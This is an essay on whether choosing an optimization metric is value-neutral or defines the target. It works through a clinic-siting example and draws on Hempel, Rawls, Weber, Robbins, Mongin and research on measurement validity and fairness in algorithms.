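# Is choosing an optimization metric value-neutral, or does it define the target?

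## What an objective does, and two ways to read "optimal"

Optimization is the search for the option that scores best on some measure. Investors use it to pick portfolios, transport planners to draw up timetables, and statisticians to fit a line to data. One early form, linear programming, became prominent in the United States and the Soviet Union during the Second World War. As Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum recount in *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* (2023), mathematicians and economists in both countries looked for the best large-scale plans on limited budgets, for anything from producing wood to allocating air forces. Governments and companies now apply the same mathematics to decisions about people, and often defend a decision by calling it optimal.

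Optimizing requires a metric, a quantity for scoring the options, and somebody has to choose it. Philosophers, economists and policy analysts disagree about what that choice does. Some think that a best option already exists and that a good metric helps people find it. On this view, a metric can be wrong because it can score the options inaccurately. Others think that no option is best until somebody picks a metric, so the people who choose it are deciding what everyone else will aim at.

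### The parts of an optimization problem

An optimization problem has three parts. There is a set of options, which mathematicians represent with a variable x. There are constraints, which rule some options out. And there is an objective function, a rule that gives every available option a score, which the optimizer then makes as high or as low as possible. In the notation of Boyd and Vandenberghe, in *Convex Optimization*, a set of course slides, the core of the problem is:

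minimize f₀(x), subject to fᵢ(x) ≤ 0 for i = 1, …, m

Here f₀ is the objective function and each fᵢ is a constraint. An optimum is an allowed x that no other allowed x beats on f₀. In Boyd and Vandenberghe's description, the user expresses what she wants by stating the problem, and an algorithm then selects x.

Suppose three households live along a straight road, at kilometres 0, 1 and 10, and a health authority wants to build one clinic for them somewhere on that road. If the clinic is at x, the three journeys are |x|, |x − 1| and |x − 10| kilometres long. The authority has to turn those three numbers into one score, and there are several reasonable ways to do it.

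It could minimize the total length of the journeys, which puts the clinic at kilometre 1. Moving the clinic a little in either direction lengthens two journeys and shortens only one, so any move away from kilometre 1 increases the total. This location is the median of the three households' positions, so the clinic would stay there even if the distant household lived at kilometre 100.

Or the authority could square the length of each journey before adding, so that one long trip counts for more than several short ones with the same total length. The sum is x² + (x − 1)² + (x − 10)², which simplifies to 3x² − 22x + 101. It is smallest where its slope, 6x − 22, is zero, at x = 11/3, or about 3.67, which is the ordinary average of 0, 1 and 10.

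A third authority might care only about the longest journey. It would put the clinic at kilometre 5, halfway between the two outermost households, and the household at kilometre 1 would have no influence on the location. The last two rules are textbook objectives. *A Center in Your Neighborhood* (2019), a paper on fairness in siting facilities, uses their usual names, k-means for the squares and k-center for the longest journey.

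| Clinic at | Total distance (km) | Sum of squared distances (km²) | Longest journey (km) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **10** | 82 | 9 |
| 3.67 | 12.67 | **60.67** | 6.33 |
| 5 | 14 | 66 | **5** |

Constraints also affect which site is optimal. Suppose the authority minimizes total distance but adds a rule that nobody may travel more than 6 kilometres. The rule leaves only the sites between 4 and 6, and the clinic goes to 4. So the same concern for the remote household puts the clinic at 5 when it is the objective and at 4 when it is a constraint. Laufer and colleagues note that optimal solutions tend to sit at the limit set by a constraint that somebody added for ethical reasons, as when a profit-seeking developer builds the minimum number of rent-stabilized flats required. They also find assumptions in the list of options. For example, the authority would have been solving a different problem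 if it had considered running a minibus.

Every number in the table is a mathematical fact. A resident who wants the clinic at 5 doesn't dispute that the total distance there is 14 kilometres. But the arithmetic gives no reason for judging the sites by one column rather than another, and adding more columns doesn't help. For example, the sum of the two longest journeys is exactly 10 kilometres at every site between 0.5 and 5.5, so all three candidates tie on that measure.

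Han, Jerrett and Anshelevich (2022), in *Optimizing Multiple Simultaneous Objectives for Voting and Facility Location*, observe that policy makers often refuse to commit to one objective, since average distance (a utilitarian measure) and longest distance (an egalitarian one) each have merits. They prove that some available site always comes within a factor of 1 + √2, about 2.41, of the best possible result on both objectives at once. On the clinic road, the site at 3.67 is only about 27 percent worse than the best on both total distance and longest journey, and every other site does worse than that on at least one of the two. This compromise lowers the stakes of the disagreement, but minimizing the larger percentage loss is itself an objective, and a resident who thinks total distance matters far more will not accept it. Han and colleagues say that they side-step the question of which objective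 is best.

### Conditional and unconditional claims

The sentence "the optimal site is at kilometre 1" has two readings. It may mean that kilometre 1 is best according to total distance, which is a conditional claim that the table proves. Or the speaker may offer it as a reason to build there. The speaker is then claiming unconditionally that kilometre 1 is the best site. That is a value judgment, meaning a sincere assertion that something is good, better, just or to be done.

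The philosopher Carl Hempel made the same distinction in *Science and Human Values* (1960), between "relative, or instrumental" and "absolute, or categorical" judgments of value. He imagined that careful research had confirmed that strict upbringing breeds resentment, guilt and anxiety, and that permissive upbringing produces happier and more resourceful children. Hempel argued that this would show that permissive upbringing is better *if* we want our children to become happy, secure and creative, but not that it is better absolutely. A relative judgment is a claim that a course of action leads to a goal, or that the goal is out of reach without it, so we can restate it without moral vocabulary. For example, we can restate the conditional claim about the clinic without the word "best" as "no point on the road has a smaller total distance than kilometre 1".

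People can therefore agree on the conditional claim and disagree about the goal. In *A History of Metaethics and Values in Science*, Franco attributes this point to Hempel's contemporary Herbert Feigl, who held that claims about means and ends are plainly empirical and that someone may accept such a claim while rejecting the end. Hempel took the point further with Laplace's demon, an imaginary intelligence that can calculate the whole future of the universe. The demon could describe every consequence of each choice in full detail, but we would still have to judge which set of consequences was best.

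Hempel also held the stronger view that a categorical judgment such as "killing is evil" expresses a standard and is neither true nor false. Many philosophers reject that view, but the distinction between conditional and unconditional claims does not depend on it. A resident who thinks it simply true that the clinic ought to stand at 5 can still see that this is a different claim from "5 minimizes the longest journey".

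In practice people slide from one reading to the other, because the word "optimal" is so easily used without its "according to". Laufer and colleagues call it a category error to describe something as optimal when neither the decision nor the goal is clear. They also point out how little the bare word guarantees. Replace "minimize" with "maximize" in the clinic problem, keep to the stretch of road between the outermost households, and the optimum is kilometre 10, with a total of 19 kilometres of travel. This is the worst site on that stretch by total distance, and it is a perfectly genuine solution to the problem as stated. (There are honest uses for such a calculation; Boyd and Vandenberghe recommend flipping the sign of the objective to find out how bad things could get.)

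Worse, a person can present *any* decision as the solution to some optimization problem, as Laufer and colleagues observe. Suppose a councillor owns land at kilometre 7. If the authority minimizes squared distances and gives the farthest household four and a third times the weight of each of the others, the optimum is exactly kilometre 7. The arithmetic is correct, so any fault in the result comes from the choice of weights.

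Nobody seriously disputes the conditional claims. The disagreement is about what a person adds when she goes from calling something "best according to this metric" to calling it "best". Two ideas from philosophy help state this disagreement precisely.

### Which explains which?

In Plato's dialogue *Euthyphro*, Euthyphro agrees to define the pious as what all the gods love. Socrates asks whether the gods love pious things because they are pious, or whether the things are pious because the gods love them. Euthyphro concedes that the gods love pious things *because* they are pious. But Socrates argues that a thing is dear to the gods because they love it, just as a thing is carried because somebody carries it. So being pious and being dear to the gods cannot be the same, even if exactly the same acts are both.

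The philosopher Crispin Wright turned this into a general question, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* explains in detail. Take any quality F and any suitable judge, and suppose both parties to a dispute accept the following:

x is F if and only if the judge, under the right conditions, judges that x is F.

Socrates and Euthyphro both accept a statement of this form. They differ over what Wright calls the order of determination, that is, whether the judgments track facts that are already settled or settle the facts themselves. Wright proposes four conditions for telling the two cases apart, and he thinks that judgments settle the facts about colour but track the facts about shape. Being red is, roughly, being judged red by normal observers in ordinary good light, so their judgments determine which things are red. With shape, measuring the sides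 and angles overrides visual judgments, so those judgments can only track it. Even with colour, a judgment made in the dark or by someone colour-blind does not determine what is red.

Metrics raise the same question. Suppose the health authority has adopted a metric, and everyone agrees that a site is the best one if and only if it scores best on that metric. Was the site already the best, with the authority choosing a metric that identifies it, or is it the best because it scores best on the metric the authority adopted? The scores can't settle this, since the best site would always score best under either answer. The question doesn't arise for the conditional claim, because being best according to total distance is the same thing as having the smallest total distance.

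### Three kinds of procedure

In *A Theory of Justice*, the political philosopher Rawls (1999) addressed a similar problem about procedures. He distinguished them by whether there is a standard for the right result that is independent of the procedure and, if so, whether the procedure is guaranteed to produce a result that meets it.

Perfect procedural justice has both a standard of fairness set before the procedure begins and a procedure that meets it. For example, several people want to divide a cake, and they all know that the fair division is an equal one. If one person cuts the cake and takes the last piece, he will cut equal slices to get as much as possible for himself.

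A criminal trial is Rawls's example of imperfect procedural justice. The court should convict the defendant if and only if he committed the offence, but no set of rules reaches the right verdict every time. Because the standard for a correct verdict is independent of the trial, people can call the conviction of an innocent person a miscarriage of justice even if the court followed every rule.

In pure procedural justice, there is no independent standard for judging the outcome. If people make a series of fair bets, freely and without cheating, the final distribution of money is fair, whatever it is. Rawls adds that somebody must actually carry the procedure out. Almost any distribution could have come from a run of fair bets, so the mere possibility that it did doesn't justify it. The councillor's land at kilometre 7 shows why this condition matters for metrics. If adopting a metric can make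 an option the best one, the metric should be one that somebody actually adopted under fair conditions, not one that an analyst fitted to the answer afterwards.

Plato's question helps distinguish Rawls's categories. In both the cake case and the betting case, the procedure never yields a wrong result, and a spectator who only tallied outcomes could not tell them apart. They differ in the order of explanation. The cutting procedure is good because it gives equal slices, whereas the gamblers' final holdings are fair because the bets were. Only in the trial can the procedure yield a wrong result, since a verdict can differ from the truth. So if people can sensibly say that an option scored best and was still the wrong choice, that is some evidence that they have a standard independent of the score, though it leaves open where the standard came from.

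### Independent of the metric, dependent on minds

Calling the best option metric-independent means that something settled it before, and apart from, the choice of metric. This is a much weaker claim than mind-independence, the idea that values exist apart from any mind, as mass and charge do. People often confuse the two and so dismiss the weaker claim. A dying patient may want above all to be at home. Her wish exists before anybody devises a score for the quality of her care, and a score that ignores it mismeasures that care. The wish is still a fact about her mind and would not exist without her.

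In an example that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Wright, a person who has the concept of pain judges that she is in pain if and only if she is. Although pain is mental, her judgment does not produce it; she makes the judgment because she is in pain.

Rawls's examples have the same structure. The Cambridge Rawls Lexicon's entry *Procedural justice* (2015) describes a two-person version of the cake-cutting example in which each person ends up with at least half by her own estimation. That standard depends on what the two people value, but it exists before either of them cuts the cake. Rawls also observes that utilitarians, who hold that the right institutions are those that produce the greatest net balance of satisfaction, have an independent standard for judging any distribution. Although satisfaction is a state of mind, this standard is prior to the institutions or statistics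 a government uses to pursue it.

So the idea that values come from people does not settle the dispute about metrics. Suppose the three households had all decided, before anyone mentioned a formula, that what mattered to them was sparing any of them a long journey. Then kilometre 5 had a claim to be the best site before the authority calculated anything, and that claim rested only on what the households wanted. This leaves open how often people's wishes are that definite, and what happens to the claim when they are not.

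### Four views

Four views on this question have serious defenders, and they disagree about the target. "Target" here means what a metric's users want to achieve, whether or not the metric captures it.

On the neutral-instrument view, values determine the ends and optimization only finds the means, so the residents or their representatives decide what the clinic is for and use the calculation to find where to put it.

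On the measurement view, the target exists before the metric, and the metric estimates it more or less accurately. Total distance might therefore be a poor proxy (a metric that stands in for a harder-to-measure target) for what the residents need.

According to the constitutive view, choosing the metric defines the target, so no site on the road was best until the authority chose a metric.

The completion view holds that the target is partly settled before anyone chooses a metric, and that the choice settles the rest. For example, a site at kilometre 12 is farther from every household than one at kilometre 10, so what people already want is enough to rule it out. But their wishes may not decide between kilometres 1 and 5 until someone commits to a way of scoring the sites.

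## The view that optimization is neutral about ends

On the neutral-instrument view, an analyst reports which site best serves the purpose that the residents or their representatives have chosen, without judging whether that purpose is good. This division of labor goes back mainly to the German sociologist Max Weber and the British economist Lionel Robbins, who both accepted that choosing ends means choosing between values but denied that the choice belongs to the scientist.

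### Weber and Robbins

When Weber and his coeditors took over a social science journal, they wanted it to criticize government policy while publishing only science. Weber explained how it could do both in *Objectivity of Social Science and Social Policy*. A scientist can tell a person whether her end is achievable and whether her chosen means will achieve it. He can predict the side effects, and so work out what she would lose of other things she values by achieving it. He can also check the end for consistency and spell out the more basic standards behind it. But he can't do the weighing for her, because "an empirical science cannot tell anyone what he should do."

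A person can study a value closely without endorsing it. In a later essay, *The Meaning of Ethical Neutrality in Sociology and Economics*, Weber observed that a scholar need not share or even respect a religious conviction to find that it had a large effect on economic life.

Robbins carried this idea into English-speaking economics. In *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932), he defined economics as the science of human behaviour as "a relationship between ends and scarce means which have alternative uses". According to Howson's *The Origins of Lionel Robbins's Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (2004), this was still the most widely used definition of the subject seven decades later. Robbins inferred from it that economics is "entirely neutral between ends", whether they are noble or base. He imagined a preacher like the friar Savonarola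 converting a community from gross pleasures to a life of prayer. Vineyard rents fall, and rents rise for quarries that supply stone for churches. An economist can use the same concepts to explain prices before and after the conversion, without judging whether it was an improvement.

Robbins also used neutrality to criticize people who presented their values as economics. Sir Josiah Stamp's railway company had spared a sixteenth-century house in Birmingham that stood in the way of new sidings, and Stamp argued that attention to beauty would increase economic welfare in the long run. Robbins sympathized with the aim but disagreed with the argument. Sometimes, he wrote, "it is either bread or a lily", and people who choose beauty over material gain should not tell themselves that the gain will follow anyway.

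### Why conditional claims are neutral

The best argument for this view is that a conditional claim is true or false regardless of what anyone values. Weber argued that "x is the only means of attaining y" is the causal claim "y is an effect of x" in reverse, so its truth doesn't depend on whether anyone approves of y. He concluded that a sound proof in social science should convince even a reader from another culture who rejects the ideal that the proof serves.

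The fact that minimizing total distance favours the two households that live close together therefore does not refute the view. Weber and Robbins would agree that it favours them, and would add that the authority made that choice when it picked the objective.

Weber had a much stricter standard for what counts as a purely technical judgment than many people who now appeal to neutrality. The economist Liefmann had called it "economically correct" for producers to destroy goods when the price fell below cost. Weber's later essay lists the assumptions behind that verdict. Liefmann treated producers and consumers as if they lived forever. He ignored the distribution of power between classes, which affects who can afford the goods, and he took the side of free trade in conflicts between political groups. Weber would speak of an optimum only relative to a given set of wants, in an accepted order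 of priority, under a given economic system. Even then, he thought, one means is unambiguously the best only if the alternatives are the same in every respect that anyone values except certainty, speed and productiveness.

The sites on the clinic road fail this condition because they differ in who has to travel. By Weber's standard, then, "kilometre 1 has the smallest total distance" is a technical judgment, but "kilometre 1 is the best site" is not. Most social scientists have since turned against his ideal of neutrality, but Hammersley (2017) defends it as largely sound and thinks its critics have mostly misunderstood it.

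### Leaving the choice to others

An analyst today can go further than Weber asked and avoid committing to a single objective. She can compute the Pareto frontier and let someone else choose from it. The frontier is the set of options that no other option dominates. One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and strictly better on at least one.

Suppose the health authority cares about total distance and about the longest journey. The frontier is then every site from kilometre 1 to kilometre 5. Each kilometre further along that stretch adds one kilometre to the total and takes one off the longest journey. The councillor's land at kilometre 7 is not on the frontier, because putting the clinic at kilometre 5 instead would cut total travel from 16 kilometres to 14 and the longest journey from 7 to 5. The analyst can therefore reject the councillor's site without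 weighting either criterion, which is an advantage of the method.

But somebody chose those two criteria. If the analyst had treated each of the three households' journeys as a separate criterion, the frontier would have run from kilometre 0 to kilometre 10, because any move along the road lengthens somebody's journey. It would then have included kilometre 7, which the two criteria had excluded.

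In *On Values in Fairness Optimization with Machine Learning*, Champion (2025) examines which other judgments remain when software learns from past data to make predictions about people. Designers usually want the software to be accurate and fair to different groups, but these aims conflict. Fairness has several rival definitions. One requires equal acceptance rates across groups, another requires equal error rates, and a third requires that a given risk score mean the same thing in every group. If the groups differ in how often the predicted outcome occurs, no useful model can satisfy all three. Someone therefore has to decide which kind of fairness to measure before drawing a frontier between accuracy and fairness.

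The designers also have to decide how to search. In what Champion calls a biased search, they build priorities into the calculation from the start, for example as weights or as a limit on unfairness. In an unbiased search, the program works on all the objectives together and keeps a list of the solutions that no other solution dominates. Champion argues that both methods reliably find points on the frontier, so the aim of finding such points gives no reason to prefer either one, although the names suggest that only the unbiased search is neutral.

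Part of Champion's evidence is a test by Liu and Vicente, who used one biased and one unbiased method to predict salaries while limiting disparities between groups. The unbiased method found better solutions on parts of the frontier when the groups were men and women, and the biased method did so when the groups were racial. Two problems are limited evidence. In a wider comparison that she also reports, the biased method did slightly better on mathematically simple problems but could not produce good enough frontiers on harder ones, so the choice between methods may be less open than she suggests.

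Where the choice is open, Champion thinks it has to be made on the basis of other values. A biased search takes less computing to find a single solution, while an unbiased one takes less to map the whole frontier and is easier to update when new data arrive. The methods also differ in how precisely they let a client choose. Champion notes that evenly spaced weights don't always produce evenly spaced solutions, and the clinic is an extreme case. Suppose the analyst minimizes a weighted sum of total distance and longest journey. The optimum is kilometre 1 if total distance has the larger weight and kilometre 5 if the longest journey does. If the weights are exactly equal, all the sites from 1 to 5 tie. An analyst who tried a few unequal weights and handed over the results would have narrowed the authority's choice to two sites, perhaps without noticing.

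Champion adds that Pareto optimality itself needs an ethical justification. One justification she suggests is that people subject to a decision may have a claim against anyone imposing an avoidable loss of accuracy on them. This principle is plausible, but it is a value judgment, and analysts rely on something like it whenever they leave out dominated options.

A client with no clear preferences may still ask the analyst which point to choose. Champion mentions a common suggestion, the "knee" of the frontier, where any further small gain on one objective means a large loss on another. The clinic's frontier has no knee, since the two criteria trade off at the same rate throughout. Even where a knee exists, Weber would have refused to recommend it in the name of science, because he thought a middle course "not truer even by a hair's breadth" than the most extreme position.

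### Mongin's test

The economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin (2006), in *Value Judgments and Value Neutrality in Economics*, gives the most careful examination of the neutral-instrument view. He asks whether economists can avoid value judgments in their professional work, and whether they should. He distinguishes four positions:

- **Strong neutrality:** economists should never make value judgments in their work. Robbins is the main example.
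- **Weak neutrality:** they sometimes may and should, but the judgments they need are few, easy to identify and separable from everything else they say. Mongin finds this position in the "new welfare economics" of Abram Bergson and Paul Samuelson, who stated their value judgments separately from their definitions.
- **Weak non-neutrality:** economists make many value judgments, some of which are hard to spot or impossible to separate from judgments of fact, though a good deal of economics remains factual. This is Mongin's own position.
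- **Strong non-neutrality:** values run through all of social science, including its concepts. The Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal held this view.

To decide between them, Mongin proposes a two-stage test for statements that are not true by definition or by mathematics. An economist makes a value judgment only if, first, her statement contains an evaluative predicate, such as "good" or "just", and second, she sincerely asserts it. The second stage is needed because people often utter evaluative sentences without meaning them. An actor playing Hamlet is not making a judgment about Denmark, and a central banker may call a slowdown "bad" in a press release only to influence the markets.

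An economist who sincerely asserts that incomes in most countries are more equal than wealth by the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality, makes a judgment of fact, because "more equal by the Gini coefficient" is a factual predicate. She would make a value judgment if she said that the more equal distribution was also more just. "Kilometre 1 has the smallest total distance" also counts as neutral, and defenders of neutrality have this sort of statement in mind.

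"Living in poverty" is a harder case. Mongin classes it as a thick predicate, the philosopher Bernard Williams's term for words like "courageous" that both describe and evaluate. He imagines a development economist who says that people with enough food, basic education and health care are not poor. A critic replies that they are poor if they can afford nothing more. The two may agree on every detail of what these people eat and earn, but they disagree about how bad it is to have only the bare necessities, and they will not agree on who is poor until they discuss that. When the economist sincerely says that these people are not poor, she makes a judgment of fact and a judgment of value at once.

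She could try to separate the two by defining as poor anyone who lives on less than $5 a day. "A tenth of the population lives on less than $5 a day" is then purely factual. Mongin thinks this mistakes a thick word for an ambiguous one. A speaker can choose between the two meanings of an ambiguous word, but people decide where to draw the poverty line partly by judging which lives are unacceptably hard. The stipulation makes the statistic neutral, but not the choice to adopt it as the objective of a programme for reducing poverty, because the programme's supporters want to reduce poverty in the ordinary sense.

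Mongin gives no single verdict on "efficient" because economists use the word in so many ways. The sentence "if markets are competitive, they are efficient" can express a theorem. "Efficient" then means Pareto optimal, so that nobody could have more of what they prefer unless somebody else had less, and the test does not apply. The same sentence can also express a factual claim or a favourable evaluation, depending on what the speaker means by "efficient". The new welfare economists recognised the difference. They defined Pareto optimality by people's preferences and added, as a separate value judgment, that a move which benefits some people and harms nobody is good for society. The conditional and unconditional readings of "optimal" differ in the same way.

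### Why Mongin rejects both extremes

Myrdal argued that social scientists' values influence which subjects interest them and so enter their conclusions. Mongin replies that an economist can investigate the distribution of income in France without judging it good or bad. She may well think the subject worth studying, but that opinion does not alter the figures. Many of the quantities economists work with, such as tons of cement or numbers of supermarkets, are not evaluative.

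Mongin (2008), in *Robbins and the Separation of Ethics and Economics*, argues against strong neutrality. He says Robbins was wrong to rely on the rule, usually credited to David Hume, that no conclusion about what *ought* to be follows from premises about what *is*. Under that rule, an economist can't derive values from facts, but she can still include values among her premises. Mongin borrows a comparison from the philosopher Charles Pigden. No conclusion about hedgehogs follows from premises that don't mention hedgehogs, but nobody takes that as a reason to exclude hedgehogs from zoology. Besides, Robbins worried mainly about ethics, and economists constantly use evaluative words that are not ethical, such as "rational".

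Two moderate positions remain, and Mongin chooses between them based on cases like poverty. If some judgments combine fact and value inseparably, economists cannot state their values at the start and be neutral from then on. This seems right for words like "poor". It is a weaker objection to an analyst who is willing to say "on less than $5 a day" every time, though she must then leave others to say what her results mean for the poor.

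### From a stated end to an objective function

A more practical difficulty is that the ends clients supply may not be enough to determine what to optimize. In an example that Mongin takes from Robbins, Robinson Crusoe has a limited stock of wood and wants both to fence his land and to make good fires. A list of his ends and means does not settle how much wood he should burn. He also needs to rank combinations of different amounts of fencing, fire and wood used. This ranking serves as an objective function, and it contains information that the two ends do not.

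Mongin concludes that Robbins was wrong to describe economics in terms of ends and means at all. This is a little harsh, since Robbins did say that economics takes ends as given "in scales of relative valuation", which comes close to a ranking. But few clients have such a scale ready. Mongin imagines a politician who asks only for a better way to levy taxes with a balanced budget. The economist then has to construct the ranking herself. Weber had similarly noticed that when people agree on a broadly worded purpose, discussing the means nearly always reveals that each of them understood it differently. For example, an authority that asks for a clinic "within easy reach of everyone" gives its analyst very little help in choosing between sites at kilometres 1 and 5.

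A defender of neutrality will say that the analyst should go back and ask. Mongin thinks she would still have to make value judgments, because she has to turn scattered answers into one consistent ranking. For example, she will assume that somebody who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The usual defence of this rule is that a person whose preferences run in a circle would pay repeatedly to swap one option for the next, and end up with the original option and less money. Mongin answers that this defence assumes the person wants to keep the money. It does, but few clients would object to that. The politician's silence is the more serious problem, because different assumptions about what was left unsaid lead to different taxes.

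Economists also argue openly about ends. In the 1960s Milton Friedman proposed that central banks should make the money supply grow by a fixed percentage every year. His followers gave some thought to how a bank might do this, but Mongin notes that they mostly defended the rule itself, by weighing the lasting damage of inflation against short-lived gains in employment. The proposal had many opponents, but none of them objected that economists should not judge the objectives of policy.

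### Does efficiency bring in an end of its own?

*Ethics and the Science of Economics* (2011) also criticizes Robbins's own idea of efficiency. Robbins leaves people's ends aside and asks how they can avoid wasting means. But minimizing costs suggests an end in itself, that of having as much wealth or as many means as possible, and that end is not ethically neutral. Suppose villagers build a church by hand as an act of devotion. A consultant who shows them how to halve the labour has not helped them if the labour was part of the devotion.

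Robbins held that people want money only for what they can do with it, and that only a miser wants to accumulate it without limit. He could therefore reply that the villagers' devotion is one of their ends, and that a plan that sacrifices it is not efficient. This reply works in principle, and even according to the 2011 paper, cost minimization brings in the extra end "implicitly (though not inherently)". In practice, an analyst counts the costs for which she has figures. If the figures cover hours and wages but not devotion, her plan will save hours and wages, and calling it efficient favors those savings over devotion.

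Laera (2025), in *Value neutrality and the question of ends in teleological economic definitions*, makes a broader objection. The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises, whom Robbins followed, thought it nonsensical to call anyone's ultimate ends rational or irrational. Laera answers that this is itself a substantive position about human reason, because it assumes that all reasoning is about means. Robbins sometimes wrote as if he agreed with Mises, as when he said that if people disagree about ends, "it is a case of thy blood or mine". Laera's is a good objection to Mises's claim. It has less force against the more modest claim that training in optimization gives an analyst no special authority over what other people should want, which is all the neutral-instrument view needs.

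Colander, in *What Was "It" that Robbins Was Defining?*, defends Robbins on different grounds. He argues that Robbins meant to keep value judgments out of "economic science" only, which Robbins regarded as a small, abstract branch of what economists do. Policy advice belonged to political economy, where value judgments were welcome. Robbins said so in a 1981 lecture, and quoted a preface he wrote in 1937 to show that the idea was not new. Colander suggests a classroom test in which a teacher asks whether economic theory proves that international trade makes countries better off. Any student who says yes fails, because "better off" requires a value judgment. The teacher then asks whether theory would prove it if "better off" meant that some people gain and nobody loses, and any student who says yes to that also fails.

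If Colander is right, Robbins escapes much of the criticism, but his neutrality covers much less than people usually claim. It applies to theorems and facts, such as the figures in the clinic table. A recommendation to build at kilometre 1 is policy advice, and Robbins would have expected the economist giving it to state the values behind it.

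## The view that a metric measures a target that already exists

A client can state her values honestly and still end up with an objective function that doesn't match them. When this happens, people usually say that the metric was wrong and try to fix it, and rarely say that they have acquired a new goal. On the measurement view they are right, because the metric was only an estimate of a goal they already had.

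Universal Credit, a British benefit for people on low incomes, depends on a claimant's monthly earnings. The system measured these by adding up the wages that reached her account in a one-month period starting when she applied. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) describes a problem that Human Rights Watch found with this method. If a claimant earned £1,000 a month and her employer paid her on 30 March and again on 29 April, both payments could fall in the same period. The system then set her benefit as if she earned £2,000 a month. Her monthly wage was still £1,000, so the formula had mismeasured an amount that did not depend on it.

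The main argument for the measurement view is that a measurement can be inaccurate only if there is something it ought to match. That can't be the measurement itself, or no measurement would ever be inaccurate. So wherever it makes sense to call a metric inaccurate, something else determines what it should track. Similarly, a new formula is more accurate than the old one only if it comes closer to something other than either formula.

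People who regret a metric have sometimes just changed their minds, as a critic could object. One test is whether they would have accepted the correction if someone had pointed out the problem at the outset. The officials behind Universal Credit presumably would have, since they were trying to measure monthly wages all along. But a health authority that minimizes total distance for ten years and then starts to care about remote households may simply have a new goal, and its old metric may have measured the old goal well. The argument therefore works for many metrics, but not for every one that people later abandon.

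Monthly wages are also an easy case, because a payslip shows what the right answer was. No such record exists for the best site for a clinic, and defenders of the measurement view disagree about what could be used instead.

### What could fix the target

Some of them are moral realists, who think that some things are better than others whatever anyone thinks. Williamson (2021), in *Moral Anti-Exceptionalism*, defends a form of realism in which people often express mind-independent truths when they call things good, bad, right or wrong, and know many of these truths. On this view, kilometre 5 could be a better site than kilometre 1 even if the authority and all three households disagreed. A measure of welfare or fairness could be wrong, as a thermometer can be, even if everybody was satisfied with it.

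On a more modest version of this view, the target is whatever the affected people already want or need. Needs, unlike wants, often don't depend on minds. Williamson points out that what nourishes or poisons an animal is independent of minds, although it may concern only that animal. He calls such values parochial. A predator's catch is good for the predator and bad for the prey, and both judgments are correct.

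Parochial values give metrics something real to measure, but they don't supply a single target for a public decision. Even if the authority accurately measured how good a site is for each household, it would still have to combine the results.

Neither version requires value to have one correct set of numbers. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth discusses a model in which people use simple proxies, such as test scores for education, in place of a complex "true utility". Decision theorists normally treat utility functions as equivalent if they differ only in their zero point and unit, like temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit, because such functions always favour the same options. Both versions do require an answer to how much of one good is worth giving up for another, but people's wishes may not include an exact rate of exchange, even when they are definite enough to show that a metric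 is bad.

### Testing whether a metric measures its target

A construct is an abstract quantity that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or social status. Social scientists operationalize a construct by specifying how to put a number on it. They use a set of tests to assess construct validity, which is the extent to which that number captures the construct.

Jacobs and Wallach start with height, where the idea of a target that exists before the measurement is easiest to accept. They write each reading as the person's true height plus an error:

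reading = h + ε

If the errors average out to zero, the average of many readings gets closer to h as the number of readings grows. Repetition doesn't correct errors that lean in one direction. For example, both men and women overstate their height on dating websites, but men do so more often and by more. Someone also has to decide what counts as height, such as whether to include shoes, or whether sitting height matters more for a person who uses a wheelchair.

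An unobservable construct can be measured only through indirect evidence. Many American school districts score teachers with "value-added" models, which estimate how much a teacher contributes to students' progress. One widely used system, EVAAS, infers this from changes in test scores. Roughly, it treats a student's score as the local average plus the effects of the student's present and past teachers, each weighted by their share of the teaching.

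A metric should at least be reliable, meaning that similar inputs should give similar results. Tim Clifford, a respected New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience, got 6 out of 100 from a value-added model one year and 96 the next. His teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much.

Jacobs and Wallach then distinguish seven aspects of validity. Face validity is whether the results look plausible, and a jump from 6 to 96 does not. Content validity is whether the measure covers the whole construct and nothing else. This depends on whether people agree about what the construct is, and whether the measure includes the right variables and combines them correctly. EVAAS leaves out any good a teacher does that never affects a test score, and simply adding up teachers' effects may misrepresent how students learn.

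Convergent validity is agreement with other, already validated measures of the same construct. Sarah Wysocki, a fifth-grade teacher, received a low value-added score that conflicted with excellent reviews from her principal, her colleagues and her students' parents. Agreement is limited evidence, because two measures with the same flaw will also agree. If two programs for predicting crime both count arrests instead of crimes, their agreement is little evidence that either is accurate.

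For discriminant validity, the researcher checks whether the measure is picking up something else. EVAAS consistently gave lower scores to teachers at schools with more poor students, non-white students, English learners and students in special education. Perhaps better teachers avoid those schools, but Jacobs and Wallach think it far more likely that the scores reflect social inequalities. They discuss this finding as a harmful consequence of the scores, but it is also a reason to suspect that EVAAS partly measures who is in the classroom. (Researchers found a similar problem in American health care, where programs used the cost of patients' care to estimate their needs.)

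Predictive validity is whether the scores predict relevant things that were not used to calculate them. For example, a good measure of teaching might predict how observers rate a teacher's lessons. Hypothesis validity is whether the scores support substantial claims about the construct, which is unlikely if they vary greatly from year to year.

Most of this fits the measurement view well, since each test compares the metric with something outside it. The seventh aspect, consequential validity, fits less well because it concerns what happens when people use the measure. Districts fired teachers with low scores, and some teachers responded by teaching to the test. Jacobs and Wallach say that assessing these effects means asking "What world do we wish to live in?", which is not a question about accuracy. In their example, a kitchen designer sets the height of a countertop by the client's standing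 height. If the client uses a wheelchair, the countertop may be out of reach even if the measurement is perfect. A defender of the measurement view can answer that the target was always a countertop the client could use, and that standing height was a poor proxy for it. This is a good answer when the purpose is as clear as it is here.

This view is much less helpful when people disagree about the construct itself. The program COMPAS scores the risk that an American defendant will reoffend. Angwin and colleagues found that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants. The company behind it replied that the program was fair because a high-risk rating meant the same probability of reoffending for both groups. Both claims could be true because the two sides used different definitions of fairness from Champion's list. Jacobs and Wallach conclude that the dispute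 is about values and that presenting it as mathematics hides this from the people affected. Validity tests can begin only after somebody has said which understanding of fairness the metric should capture. A moral realist may insist that one understanding is correct, but she will need a moral argument to show it.

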